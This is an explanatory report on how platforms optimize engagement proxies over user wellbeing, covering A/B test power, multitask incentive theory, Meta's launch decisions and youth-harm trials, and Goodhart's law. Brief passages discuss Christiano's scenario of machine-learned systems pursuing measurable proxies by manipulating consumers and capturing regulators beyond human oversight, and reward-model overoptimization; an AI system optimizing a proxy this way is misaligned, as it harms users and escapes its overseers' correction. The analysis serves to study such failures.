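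Small effects matter because companies make many changes. Fifty launches that each lowered satisfaction by 0.002 standard deviations would together lower it by 0.1, and an ordinary test would probably miss each one. But if the company kept some users off all fifty, it could detect the combined effect with 16/0.1² = 1,600 survey answers per arm. A survey can therefore show whether a year's changes have left people more or less satisfied, even if it is useless for choosing between two versions of a feed.

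Collecting more survey responses doesn't help if the respondents are unrepresentative. Suppose 600 of an app's 1,000 users are satisfied and 400 are not, and a redesign drives away 100 of the dissatisfied. Satisfaction among the remaining users rises from 60% to 67%, although nobody is happier. The retention rate would show the departures that the survey misses. Surveys do correct one bias in the logs, though. A small group of heavy users often accounts for most clicks and likes, whereas a company can show a survey to a random sample of users.

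### Falling back on engagement

A/B tests can attribute a change in retention to a product version, but most of them give no clear answer. To estimate the chance of detecting an effect, Microsoft's experimentation team multiplies the chance that a product change moves the metric by the chance that the test detects the movement. If one change in ten affects a metric, and tests detect half of those effects, a team will detect a real effect in only 5% of its tests. The team then has little evidence for choosing between versions.

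*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) shows how strongly this favours engagement. Chou, who works at Netflix, writes that the vast majority of changes to a digital subscription service have effects on retention that only very large experiments can detect. The paper's worked case compares two quicker measures, "clicks" and the later, more valuable "plays", across 50 variants in 15 A/B tests. Clicks changed significantly in about 60% of the variants and plays in about 25%. Relative to the noise, effects on clicks varied about six times as much as effects on plays.

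Chou then worked out how much weight a team should give clicks and plays if all it wants is more plays. With fewer than about 2 million people per arm, the best weight on plays is zero, so the team does best to look only at clicks. The best weight on plays is 48% at 5 million people per arm, the typical size, and about 90% at 25 million.

This works only while clicks and plays tend to move together, as they did in those 15 tests. Chou also simulated changes that have no effect on the goal. Unless the proxy tracked the goal perfectly, a team that judged by the proxy alone launched far more than 5% of these changes, and that share rose as the tests grew. A larger test gives the team stronger evidence that clicks rose, but no more reason to think that anything else did. Zito, Greaves and colleagues found in *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short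 term, the worse it is at detecting long-term movements in the goal.

Short tests are still usually a good guide to long-term effects. Sigerson and colleagues cite a review of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The workshop participants agreed that effects rarely change sign, and that a metric's short-run value is often hard to beat as a forecast of its long-run value. They listed exceptions, including changes to the quality of content. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, and a team with a three-week deadline might well have dropped the change. By three months, watch time had risen above that of the comparison group.

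All this evidence concerns how well an early business metric predicts a later one. For example, *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) scores proxies by how often they move detectably, and in the same direction as a "north star", the metric a company ultimately wants to raise. The paper illustrates the method with 554 A/B tests. A company could use the same method to find proxies for wellbeing, but only if it had measured wellbeing in many past experiments.

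Engineers are also used to predicting engagement. Cunningham observes that this is a well-defined technical problem with a record of success, while judging the quality of content is open-ended and hard to validate. Engineers often add that engagement reveals what users want and that judging quality on their behalf is paternalistic.

### When rewarded and unrewarded work compete

A team that can't measure wellbeing might still look after it out of professional pride. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses a model of pay to work out whether a target for something else would weaken that effort. It starts with critics' fear that teachers paid according to test scores will drill basic skills and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

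In a simple version of the model, a worker puts effort t₁ into a task that the employer can measure and t₂ into one that it can't. The employer observes t₁ plus random noise with variance σ², and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit observed. The worker's private cost is

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + kt₁t₂ − m(t₁ + t₂)

Here m stands for the worker's own motivation, which gets some of both tasks done without any bonus. The tasks compete if k is above 0 (it must stay below 1), because effort on one then makes effort on the other more tiring. The worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to make αt₁ − C as large as possible. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

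t₁ + kt₂ = m + α and t₂ + kt₁ = m

and solving these together gives

t₁ = m/(1 + k) + α/(1 − k²)

t₂ = m/(1 + k) − kα/(1 − k²)

A larger bonus therefore raises effort on the measured task and lowers effort on the other. With k = 0.5 and m = 1.5, a worker who gets no bonus puts 1 unit of effort into each task. With a bonus of 0.6, the worker puts 1.8 units into the measured task and 0.6 into the unmeasured one. If a unit of measured work is worth 1 to the employer and a unit of unmeasured work is worth 3, the total value falls from 4 to 3.6, while measured effort, the only number the employer can see, rises by 80%.

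To find the best bonus, let b₁ and b₂ be the values of a unit of each task, and r the worker's aversion to risk. The joint gain to employer and worker is

b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ − C − ½rσ²α²

The last term is the cost of making the worker's pay depend on luck. Raising α slightly increases t₁ at the rate 1/(1 − k²) and reduces t₂ at k times that rate. At the worker's chosen efforts, the marginal cost is α for the measured task and zero for the other. The joint gain is therefore largest when

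(b₁ − kb₂ − α)/(1 − k²) = rσ²α

which gives

α = (b₁ − kb₂)/(1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

The best bonus shrinks as the measurement gets noisier, as it does in standard one-task models. The new term, −kb₂, lowers the bonus even when the employer measures the first task perfectly, because rewarding that task draws effort away from the other. In the example, b₁ − kb₂ = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the employer would want to pay the worker for scoring badly. Since anyone can score badly without effort, the best practical bonus is zero.

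Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for a builder who has no preference between the tasks and will do some work without a bonus. If an unmeasured quality, such as attention to detail, is essential to the job, any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to put no effort into that quality, which makes the job worthless. A fixed payment is then best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

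On a platform, the executives are the employer and a product team is the worker. The measured task is raising engagement, and the unmeasured task is improving users' lives. The noise term helps explain why executives who care about retention still give teams engagement targets, since retention is the noisier measure and the best reward for a measure gets weaker as its noise increases. The tasks also compete for time, because engineers who are tuning notifications can't spend the same hours finding out why Chloe was disappointed.

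Some work serves both aims, though. Engineers who learn what Chloe needed might help her and keep her as a user. If working on one task makes the other easier, k is negative and the formula gives a larger bonus. How much an engagement target harms wellbeing therefore depends partly on how much of a team's work serves both aims, which probably differs between a sleep app with a useful exercise and an endless video feed.

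A more serious mismatch is that the employer in the model wants both tasks done, while executives may value wellbeing only as far as it keeps people subscribed. If so, their b₂ is small, and a strong engagement target serves them well whatever it does to users. Weak incentives would be better for users, but the executives have no reason of their own to choose them.

The model also assumes pay in proportion to results, but product teams work for promotions and annual reviews. That probably matters less than the difference between employees and gradient descent. Engineers may do good work that nobody rewards, and m represents this. A training procedure has no m, and an outcome missing from its loss changes only through its connection with outcomes the loss includes. A company also cannot apply the fixed wage to a machine learning model, because a model without an objective learns nothing.

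Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence. Franchise owners pay at most 10% of sales in royalties, and they own the business, so they lose money if they neglect it. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. This fits the model, since a bonus on sales might lead managers to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own, but other explanations could fit too.

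Another remedy the model suggests is to give easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A platform could make a team with no engagement target responsible for wellbeing. That team would still need the power to stop a launch, because otherwise the A/B tests would keep selecting for engagement.

### Whether machine learning widens the gap

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that machine learning will make the imbalance between measurable and unmeasured goals much worse. In his example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for messages that would. But no quick result shows whether someone has helped Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, so the helper has to understand why a given kind of help would lead to a good decision.

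Trial and error favours goals that people can measure quickly. Machine learning strengthens trial and error by letting people try a huge number of strategies, and Christiano expects this to add to the pressures that already push institutions towards measurable goals. People will notice some of the damage, improve the proxies and forbid the worst abuses. As systems grow more complex, he argues, these repairs will become too hard for human reasoning and will also depend on trial and error with an easily measured objective. He foresees companies that still deliver value as measured by profit, but mostly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

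His claim, as Clarke (2020) restates it in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, is that machine learning is *differentially* good at pursuing easily measured goals, meaning better at these than at goals that are hard to measure. It could help with both kinds and still widen the gap between them. The history of the field gives this some support. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers could easily find a good enough proxy for many of the tasks on which the field has made the most progress.

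People are more likely to notice a bad objective when it produces absurd results. George Dantzig, who invented a famous method for solving optimization problems, once used it to plan his own diet, and the solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he ruled out vinegar, the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually went back to using common sense. Dantzig could see that these diets were absurd before he ate anything, but a feed that makes people slightly less satisfied looks normal to the engineers who run it.

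The best reply to Christiano is that better models will also make it possible to measure things that are now hard to measure. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, suggested in a comment on Christiano's post that the argument depends on human reasoning staying about as strong as it is now, although people could use AI to improve it. The same technology that finds the most clickable headline can also check every headline and flag the misleading ones. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe expected generative AI to make such quality labels cheaper and faster to produce, though they called this part of their discussion speculative.

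The platforms' record partly supports this reply. In 2012 YouTube stopped optimizing for clicks alone and added watch time. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. By 2023 Kuaishou could train a ranking system on return times, a signal that would once have been far too sparse and slow to use. Better methods have repeatedly let companies replace a crude target with a harder one. But the newer targets are still things people do inside the app that make money for its owner.

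Models can't easily infer wellbeing from the logs. Some platforms already predict survey answers for people who were never asked, though one reported a typical correlation with real answers of only about 0.2. Such a model produces a score for everyone, but it can detect a change in satisfaction only if the change shows up in the data it reads. Sigerson and colleagues warn that when long-term effects are estimated from short-term signals, the margins of error are often too narrow because they ignore possible bias in the signals. They cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which various sophisticated statistical methods applied to ordinary usage data often misestimated the long-term effect and sometimes got its sign wrong.

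A measure can also fail once people start to aim at it. One participant in the workshop gave the example of a team that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict much about activity on day 60. A predicted satisfaction score could fail in the same way. Christiano contrasts increasing reported life satisfaction, which is easy to measure, with actually helping someone live a good life.

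So far, the reply works best for properties that a person can check soon, such as whether a headline is misleading. Engineers can compare a model's labels with human judgements the same day and correct its mistakes. To learn whether a year of late-night videos has left Ben worse off, researchers have to wait a year, ask people like Ben, and compare them with people who had a different feed. A better model can reduce the number of people they need to ask, but they still have to wait a year.

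Christiano's forecast of a widening gap is harder to test, because a test would need a long series of wellbeing measurements to compare with the engagement data. With tens of thousands of experiments a year, most of them too small or too short to detect an effect on satisfaction, he would expect the gap to grow. These conditions don't show that it has grown or make the problem insoluble. In the example of the fifty launches, 1,600 answers per arm would be enough to detect an effect. The harder part is keeping an old version of the product running and withholding a year of changes from some users, which several companies already do to measure their own growth.

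## How usage metrics settle design decisions inside companies

A large platform runs at least ten thousand tests a year, and after each one someone decides whether to launch the change. Outsiders seldom see how companies make these decisions. Meta is the best-documented case because its executives tell investors every quarter which changes raised usage, and leaks and lawsuits have made some of its internal documents public.

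### From the earnings call to the launch review

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, said revenue depends on how engaging the apps are and how well Meta turns that engagement into money. The number of ads shown rose by 14% over the year and the average price by 12%. Together, these increases account for the 27% growth in ad revenue, to $59.4 billion.

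New users account for little of this increase. The number of people using Meta's apps each day grew by only 3%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The average person therefore saw about 11% more ads (1.14/1.03 = 1.107), which Li credited to both more time in the apps and more ads per minute. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that the daily count had reached 3.64 billion by the third quarter, again up 3%.

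Li then told investors what engineers had done to raise engagement. Her most specific example was an update to how Instagram ranks Reels, its short videos. She called it the largest improvement from a single release so far. The new model draws on more of each person's history and runs faster. It "drove a 15 basis point increase in sessions on Instagram", which is a 0.15% rise. A session is roughly one visit to the app.

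Two billion people use Instagram every day. Even if each of them opened it only once, a 0.15% increase in sessions would add three million visits a day, and many people open it far more often. If Instagram brings in half of Meta's ad revenue, and that revenue rises in proportion to sessions, the update is worth about $45 million a quarter. Both assumptions are rough, but the estimate shows why a company would care about a change that no user could notice.

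Li added that reshares and time spent rose especially sharply, and called both strong indicators that the system was matching people with the right content. Measured by time spent, the hour of videos Ben regretted watching would also count as a good match.

The next quarter, time per Instagram user reached a record, and ranking launches raised time spent on Reels by over 4%, according to *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026). Li attributed part of the gain to ranking whole sequences of Reels instead of scoring each one separately, and part to better signals about watch time. Watch time was thus both an input to the model and the kind of result Li reported. The 4% isn't comparable with the earlier 0.15%, because it combines several launches and covers only one part of the app. Some of the added time on Reels may have come from other parts of Instagram.

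Executives turn figures like these into instructions for engineers by setting goals. In 2012, for example, YouTube's leaders decided to aim for a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, according to *Measure What Matters* (2018), a book about goal-setting by the investor John Doerr. That was about ten times the 2012 level, so viewing had to grow by 78% a year for four years. YouTube reached the goal in October 2016.

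A yearly goal becomes a set of team targets. Suppose a company wants usage to grow by 10% in a year and expects all of the growth to come from product changes. If a typical successful launch adds 0.15%, the company needs 64 of them (1.0015^64 ≈ 1.10). With eight teams, each must deliver eight. Teams then have little reason to work on something that helps users without increasing usage. They also have good reason to avoid anything that lowers usage, since a launch that reduces it by 0.3% cancels the gains from two successful ones.

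Before a change goes out to everyone, managers go over its test results in a launch review. They look at the metric the team set out to raise, and usually at several guardrail metrics, which the change is not allowed to worsen. Guardrails stop one team from hitting its target by making another team's metrics worse. For example, a notifications team could bring people back by sending constant alerts, so the company might also track how many people switch alerts off. Usage can be the target or a guardrail, since a ranking team tries to raise sessions, while a safety team may have to show that its work doesn't reduce them.

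A company could also make user satisfaction a guardrail, but a much weaker one because so few people answer surveys. If 1% do, the smallest effect that a test can reliably detect is ten times as large for satisfaction as for sessions (√100 = 10). Managers who forbid any detectable fall in either number are therefore ten times as strict about sessions. They could instead require proof that satisfaction has not fallen by more than a tiny margin, but then most changes would fail simply because the survey is noisy.

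More changes will probably go through these reviews. Li told investors that agents built on large language models now help Meta's engineers test ranking changes.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

In 2020, the number of sessions served as the guardrail metric in a Facebook decision about harmful posts. The New York Times reporters Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel described the decision that November in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, using internal documents and interviews with employees.

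Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and proposed ranking those posts lower. In the first test, people saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", according to the internal summary. In a second test, the team demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

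A weaker demotion can leave a feed nearly unchanged, even if it applies to many more posts, because it changes the order only where scores were already close. The two posts in the earlier ranking example had invented scores of 0.36 and 0.20. If the model flags the first as bad for the world and the system halves its score, the post drops to 0.18 and ranks second. If the system cuts the score by only 10%, the post drops to 0.324 and still ranks first.

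The size of the penalty is one of the settings people choose by hand, and here they seem to have picked the size that gave the largest improvement without reducing sessions. Facebook did demote the posts, but the effect on usage determined how strongly.

The label was also flawed, because a user may call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world and still want to read it. A strong penalty could therefore have hidden news that people valued, and they might have visited less for that reason. But the internal summary described the results as good apart from the fall in sessions, which suggests that the team went back to work because of that fall rather than doubts about the label.

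### Instagram's Take a Break

Instagram introduced Take a Break in late 2021. The feature reminds people to stop scrolling after a time they choose, and at first users had to turn it on themselves. *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on testimony that Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave to a federal jury in Oakland in August 2026, in a case several states had brought against Meta. Internal documents showed that 1.8% of teenagers used the feature. Mosseri testified that it "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped".

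Meta had reported in its blog post about the feature that more than 90% of the people who switched it on kept it on. Both figures can be true. Out of 1,000 teenagers, 18 would switch the reminder on and, if they behaved like other users, at least 16 of them would keep it. The 90% figure leaves out the other 982. Mosseri confirmed that Meta had not told parents or the public how few teenagers used the reminder.

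The 90% retention rate counts only people who wanted the feature in the first place. Meta still reports retention this way for some of its tools. On the July 2026 call, Li said a Facebook feature that lets people adjust their own feed had retention of over 80% "among users who engage with it".

Meta could have reached more teenagers by turning the break reminder on by default and letting them turn it off. According to *Meta evitó activar por defecto una protección para adolescentes en Instagram* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency Europa Press, Meta declined to do this to avoid damaging "key metrics". That phrase could cover several metrics. If time spent was one of them, the reminder could pass Meta's review only if teenagers ignored it, because a break reminder that works reduces the time people spend on the app.

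Mosseri also faced questions about timing. The states sued in 2023, and Meta made the reminder a default for teenagers' accounts in late 2024. The states argued that Meta learned the voluntary version barely worked, kept quiet about it, and acted only under legal pressure. The sequence fits that account, but it would also fit a company responding to parents and legislators. A jury will probably never decide the matter because, as Veiga reports, Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 states that same month.

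Meta may also have had decent reasons to hesitate. Perhaps few teenagers used the reminder because few wanted it, and people tend to resent interruptions they didn't ask for. The uptake figures can't show whether the reminder helped, since a teenager can leave it on for years and dismiss it every time. Meta could have tested this by turning it on for a random group of teenagers, then asking them and a similar group without it how they slept and whether they were happy with the time they spent on the app.

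### Time-spent goals

The first two decisions each concerned one feature. In Los Angeles, jurors saw evidence about the broader goals behind such decisions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified there in February 2026. *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages* (Schulze and Leib, 2026) lists engagement among the subjects of his testimony.

Reuters reported that the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise the time people spent on the app by double-digit percentages. Lanier contrasted these with Zuckerberg's statement to Congress in 2024 that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximizing time spent. Jurors also saw a more recent document with "milestones" for Instagram, in which average daily use rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026, an increase of 15% over three years, or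 just under 5% a year.

Zuckerberg replied that Meta used to have goals for time spent but had since changed its approach, and that his statement to Congress was accurate. He described the milestones as a way for senior managers to check how the company was doing, not as goals.

A company can stop using time spent as a goal and still select for it if managers keep favoring launches that add minutes. In that case, calling it a milestone instead matters to teams whose bonuses depend on a goal, but matters less to the product. Li proudly reported time spent in both of the 2026 calls, and watch-time signals helped train the ranking model. It is harder to tell whether Meta's launch reviews work this way, because a finance chief chooses results that will interest investors, and product managers may have weighed others.

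Lanier's team also had evidence about retention. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes an internal memo showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Another document recommended bringing children in as "tweens" to win with teenagers. The memo shows that somebody at Meta had measured how well Instagram retained children below its minimum age, but it doesn't show what anyone did with the result.

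### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in that case was a 20-year-old woman from Chico, California, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley. She testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers argued that infinite scrolling, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters made both apps addictive, and that her compulsive use led to anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance). She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

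On March 25, 2026, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their apps negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers. Schulze and Leib report that the vote was ten to two on every question. The jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's was 30%, or $1.8 million. These percentages divide responsibility between the two companies and don't measure how much of her illness Instagram or YouTube caused.

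Google and Meta asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. They relied partly on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kuhl refused on June 9. According to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), she held that the law does not cover the companies' own design choices, and noted that she had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that YouTube had features that "would maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction".

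Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*, thought the companies had some strong grounds for appeal and that a higher court might reduce or remove the award.

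Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. To win damages, a plaintiff must also show that the failure contributed to her harm. In a California civil case, she must show that this is more likely than not, and at least nine of the twelve jurors must agree. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's harm, meaning that it contributed more than trivially. It did not have to be the only cause or the largest, so a juror could have believed that her home life did more damage than Instagram and still voted for her.

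California law required stronger proof for the punitive damages, namely clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Kuhl upheld those damages too, finding substantial evidence of "a willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of Instagram's underage users, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from an organization that represents the plaintiff. That finding concerns what the company knew and how it behaved, and adds little to the evidence that the app made the plaintiff ill.

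Kuhl's ruling is also narrower than her own judgment of the facts would be. A judge deciding whether to throw out a verdict considers whether the evidence was sufficient to support it, so she can uphold a verdict she would not have reached herself.

The verdict is reasonable evidence that these designs contributed to one young woman's illness, but weak evidence about their effect on the average user, which could be harmful, neutral or good. Nobody could observe how Kaley would have fared without the apps, and her lawyers chose to bring her case because it was serious. The jury considered the design features together, so the verdict doesn't show how much autoplay contributed compared with beauty filters. The jury also didn't have to decide whether any of the features existed because of a target for time spent.

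Kaley's lawsuit was a test case for about 2,000 related suits pending at the time of the verdict. A second Los Angeles trial might have shown whether another jury would agree, but Meta settled on October 30, during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap, the last defendant, settled the following Monday (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

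One award of this size would hardly affect a launch review, though thousands would. By the rough estimate above, Meta's $4.2 million is less than a tenth of what the Reels update might bring in each quarter.

### The companies' account

Meta and Google dispute the claims about both medical harm and their motives. At the trial, their lawyers pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home and said that Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. Meta argues that teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app. Google says that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. Social media addiction also has no agreed definition, according to ABA Journal, and Mosseri told the jury that he regards "problematic use" of Instagram as real but different from clinical addiction.

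The evidence of abuse is a serious objection to any claim that the apps alone made Kaley ill. It is a weaker objection to the claim the jury accepted, because a child already in distress may be more easily harmed by a product that is hard to put down. The therapist's notes have some value as evidence, though a therapist who never asked about social media would have had nothing to record.

The companies say they have repeatedly given up usage for the sake of their users. Zuckerberg told investors in early 2018 that Facebook had made changes, including showing fewer viral videos, that cut time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. That was around two minutes for each of its roughly 1.4 billion daily users. He also testified in Los Angeles that the safety of young users had always been a priority, and argued that people who were having a bad time would leave.

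The large cut in time spent in 2018 contradicts the simplest version of the plaintiffs' argument, that companies never launch a change that reduces time spent. But Zuckerberg expected the changes to strengthen the business in the long run. Similarly, YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos lowered watch time at first and later raised it. These decisions show that a company will accept lower engagement to improve retention. A harder test would be a change that executives launched even though they expected it to reduce retention permanently. The default break reminder for teenagers may be one, though Meta was already facing the states' lawsuit when it introduced the reminder.

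Meta has also complained that its opponents cherry-pick quotations from its documents. It has a point, and the decisions that become public aren't a random sample either. Employees leak documents that trouble them, and plaintiffs' lawyers show jurors the ones that help their case. Suppose a company has to choose between safety and usage 1,000 times, and chooses usage 200 times. If 10% of those 200 decisions become public but only 1% of the other 800 do, outsiders will see 20 decisions that favored usage and 8 that favored safety. The company will seem to choose usage 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

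Companies also choose which results to disclose. Meta's blog post reported the 90% figure but omitted the 1.8%, and companies have little reason to mention on an earnings call that they dropped a promising safety feature because it reduced sessions.

Two or three documented cases are enough to show that usage metrics sometimes determine what a company launches, and the "bad for the world" test shows fairly clearly how. To learn how often this happens, an independent reviewer would have to read a random sample of a company's launch reviews. Plaintiffs can already obtain internal documents before a trial, so a court could in principle order such a sample.

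## What happens when a correlated proxy is pushed hard

Usage and wellbeing are probably correlated, since people tend to abandon products that make them miserable. But a correlation that holds across a company's existing posts and features can weaken, or even become negative, once engineers select hard for usage. Launch reviews that put usage first may therefore harm users.

The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, applies Goodhart's remark to machines with badly specified goals.

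### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. No proxy is perfect, so the items with the highest scores tend to be partly good and partly lucky. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a YouTube blog post by the engineer Cristos Goodrow, describes a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The title and thumbnail of one video suggest it has footage, but it shows somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. Clicks reflect both how much people want a video and how misleading its thumbnail is, so a system that picks the most-clicked videos selects for both. Engineers can correct their forecasts by discounting high scores, but if every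 score gets the same discount, the same videos still rank highest.

In the extremal form, selection pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone observed the correlation. Facebook's "bad for the world" ratings may be an example. In a 2020 internal analysis quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, widely seen posts were rated poorly, especially those in the top 1% or 2% by reach. Perhaps reach is a decent sign of quality among ordinary posts, because friends pass on good news and useful advice, but a poor sign among posts that spread to millions. The finding would also fit a negative relationship between reach and quality at every level of reach.

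Causal Goodhart comes from mistaking a correlation for a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers need more words, but rewarding length just produces longer answers. Instagram had a similar problem with notifications. A system that sends the notifications people are most likely to tap will favour people who would have opened the app anyway, so their taps add few visits. Instagram's engineers switched to estimating how much difference each notification would make. According to an engineering post by Meta (2022), they then sent far fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement.

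The adversarial form occurs when other people change their behaviour because they know what the measure rewards. The social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more a number matters to decisions, the more people will corrupt it. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators based mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already attracted a lot of engagement, so the copies scored well too. The score did not show whether the administrators belonged to the communities their pages claimed to serve.

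### What selection does to wellbeing

Even plain selection on noise can have quite different effects, depending on the correlation. Suppose that each item has a proxy score P and an effect on wellbeing W, both measured in standard deviations from the average item, and that the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then

W = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z stands for everything that affects wellbeing and has nothing to do with the proxy. If a ranking model shows only the items above some cutoff on P, Z still averages zero among them, because the cutoff ignores Z. Therefore

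average W of the items shown = ρ × average P of the items shown

The cutoff for the top 1% of items is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The average score above a cutoff is the height of the normal curve there divided by the share selected, which gives 0.0267/0.01 = 2.67. If the score's correlation with wellbeing is 0.3, the selected items' average wellbeing is 0.3 × 2.67 = 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is −0.1, their average wellbeing is 0.27 standard deviations below the mean.

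| Items shown | Average proxy score | Average wellbeing if ρ = 0.3 | Average wellbeing if ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.53 | −0.18 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.01 | −0.34 |
| Top one in a million | 4.95 | 1.48 | −0.49 |

With a correlation of 0.3, selecting harder on the proxy keeps improving wellbeing, but only by 30% as much as selecting on wellbeing itself would. About a fifth of the items in the top 1% would still be worse than average for the people who see them. With a correlation of −0.1, each increase in selection makes people worse off. A company that logs only the proxy can't tell these two cases apart, because the second column is the same in both.

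Strathern's version of the law holds even in the favourable case. Within the top 1%, the correlation between proxy and wellbeing falls from 0.3 to about 0.1, because the proxy scores there differ little. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use "benign" for this outcome, in which the proxy becomes less and less useful for identifying the best remaining items but the goal continues to rise.

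All this assumes a normal distribution, in which scores far from the average almost never occur. Suppose instead that one item in 1,000 is a trick that scores higher on the proxy than any ordinary item and has a wellbeing effect of −1. The other items follow the normal model with a correlation of 0.3. Tricks make up 1% of the top 10% of items, where average wellbeing is 0.51, and 10% of the top 1%, where it is 0.63. The top 0.1% consists entirely of tricks, so the average drops to −1. An engineer who tightened the selection from the top 10% to the top 1% would see average wellbeing rise, and would have good reason to tighten it again.

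El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a general version of this. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If both are normally distributed, the correlation among the top-scoring items weakens very slowly as selection tightens. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail, with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution, the correlation among the top items can turn negative, and further selection then does harm. By their rough rule for heavy tails, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal is safe only for picking about the top half of the candidates. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

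Their main results treat the discrepancy as unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and give an example in which large discrepancies tend to occur in poor items, as they might if misleading videos were also the most tempting. Expected benefit then falls towards its minimum as the cutoff rises. In one version, doubling the cutoff cuts the benefit to a quarter. Which case applies to real platforms is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how heavy-tailed actual proxies are.

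### Cunningham's model of engagement and retention

Companies can use retention to notice when an engagement target has gone wrong, because some of the people it serves badly will leave. To explain which faults this is likely to correct, Cunningham treats each item as having five attributes: predicted engagement, retentiveness, quality, sensitivity and preference. Retentiveness is how much seeing the item adds to a user's long-run retention. Nobody can observe it directly, so companies have to infer it from experiments. Quality covers things like whether a headline is misleading or an account posts spam. Sensitivity covers nudity, bad language, abuse and hate speech. Preference is the user's answer to a question such as whether they want to see more posts like this.

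Cunningham then gives the sign of the relationship between each pair:

| | Engagement | Quality | Sensitivity | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retentiveness | + | + | 0 | + |
| Engagement | | − | + | + |
| Quality | | | 0 | 0 |
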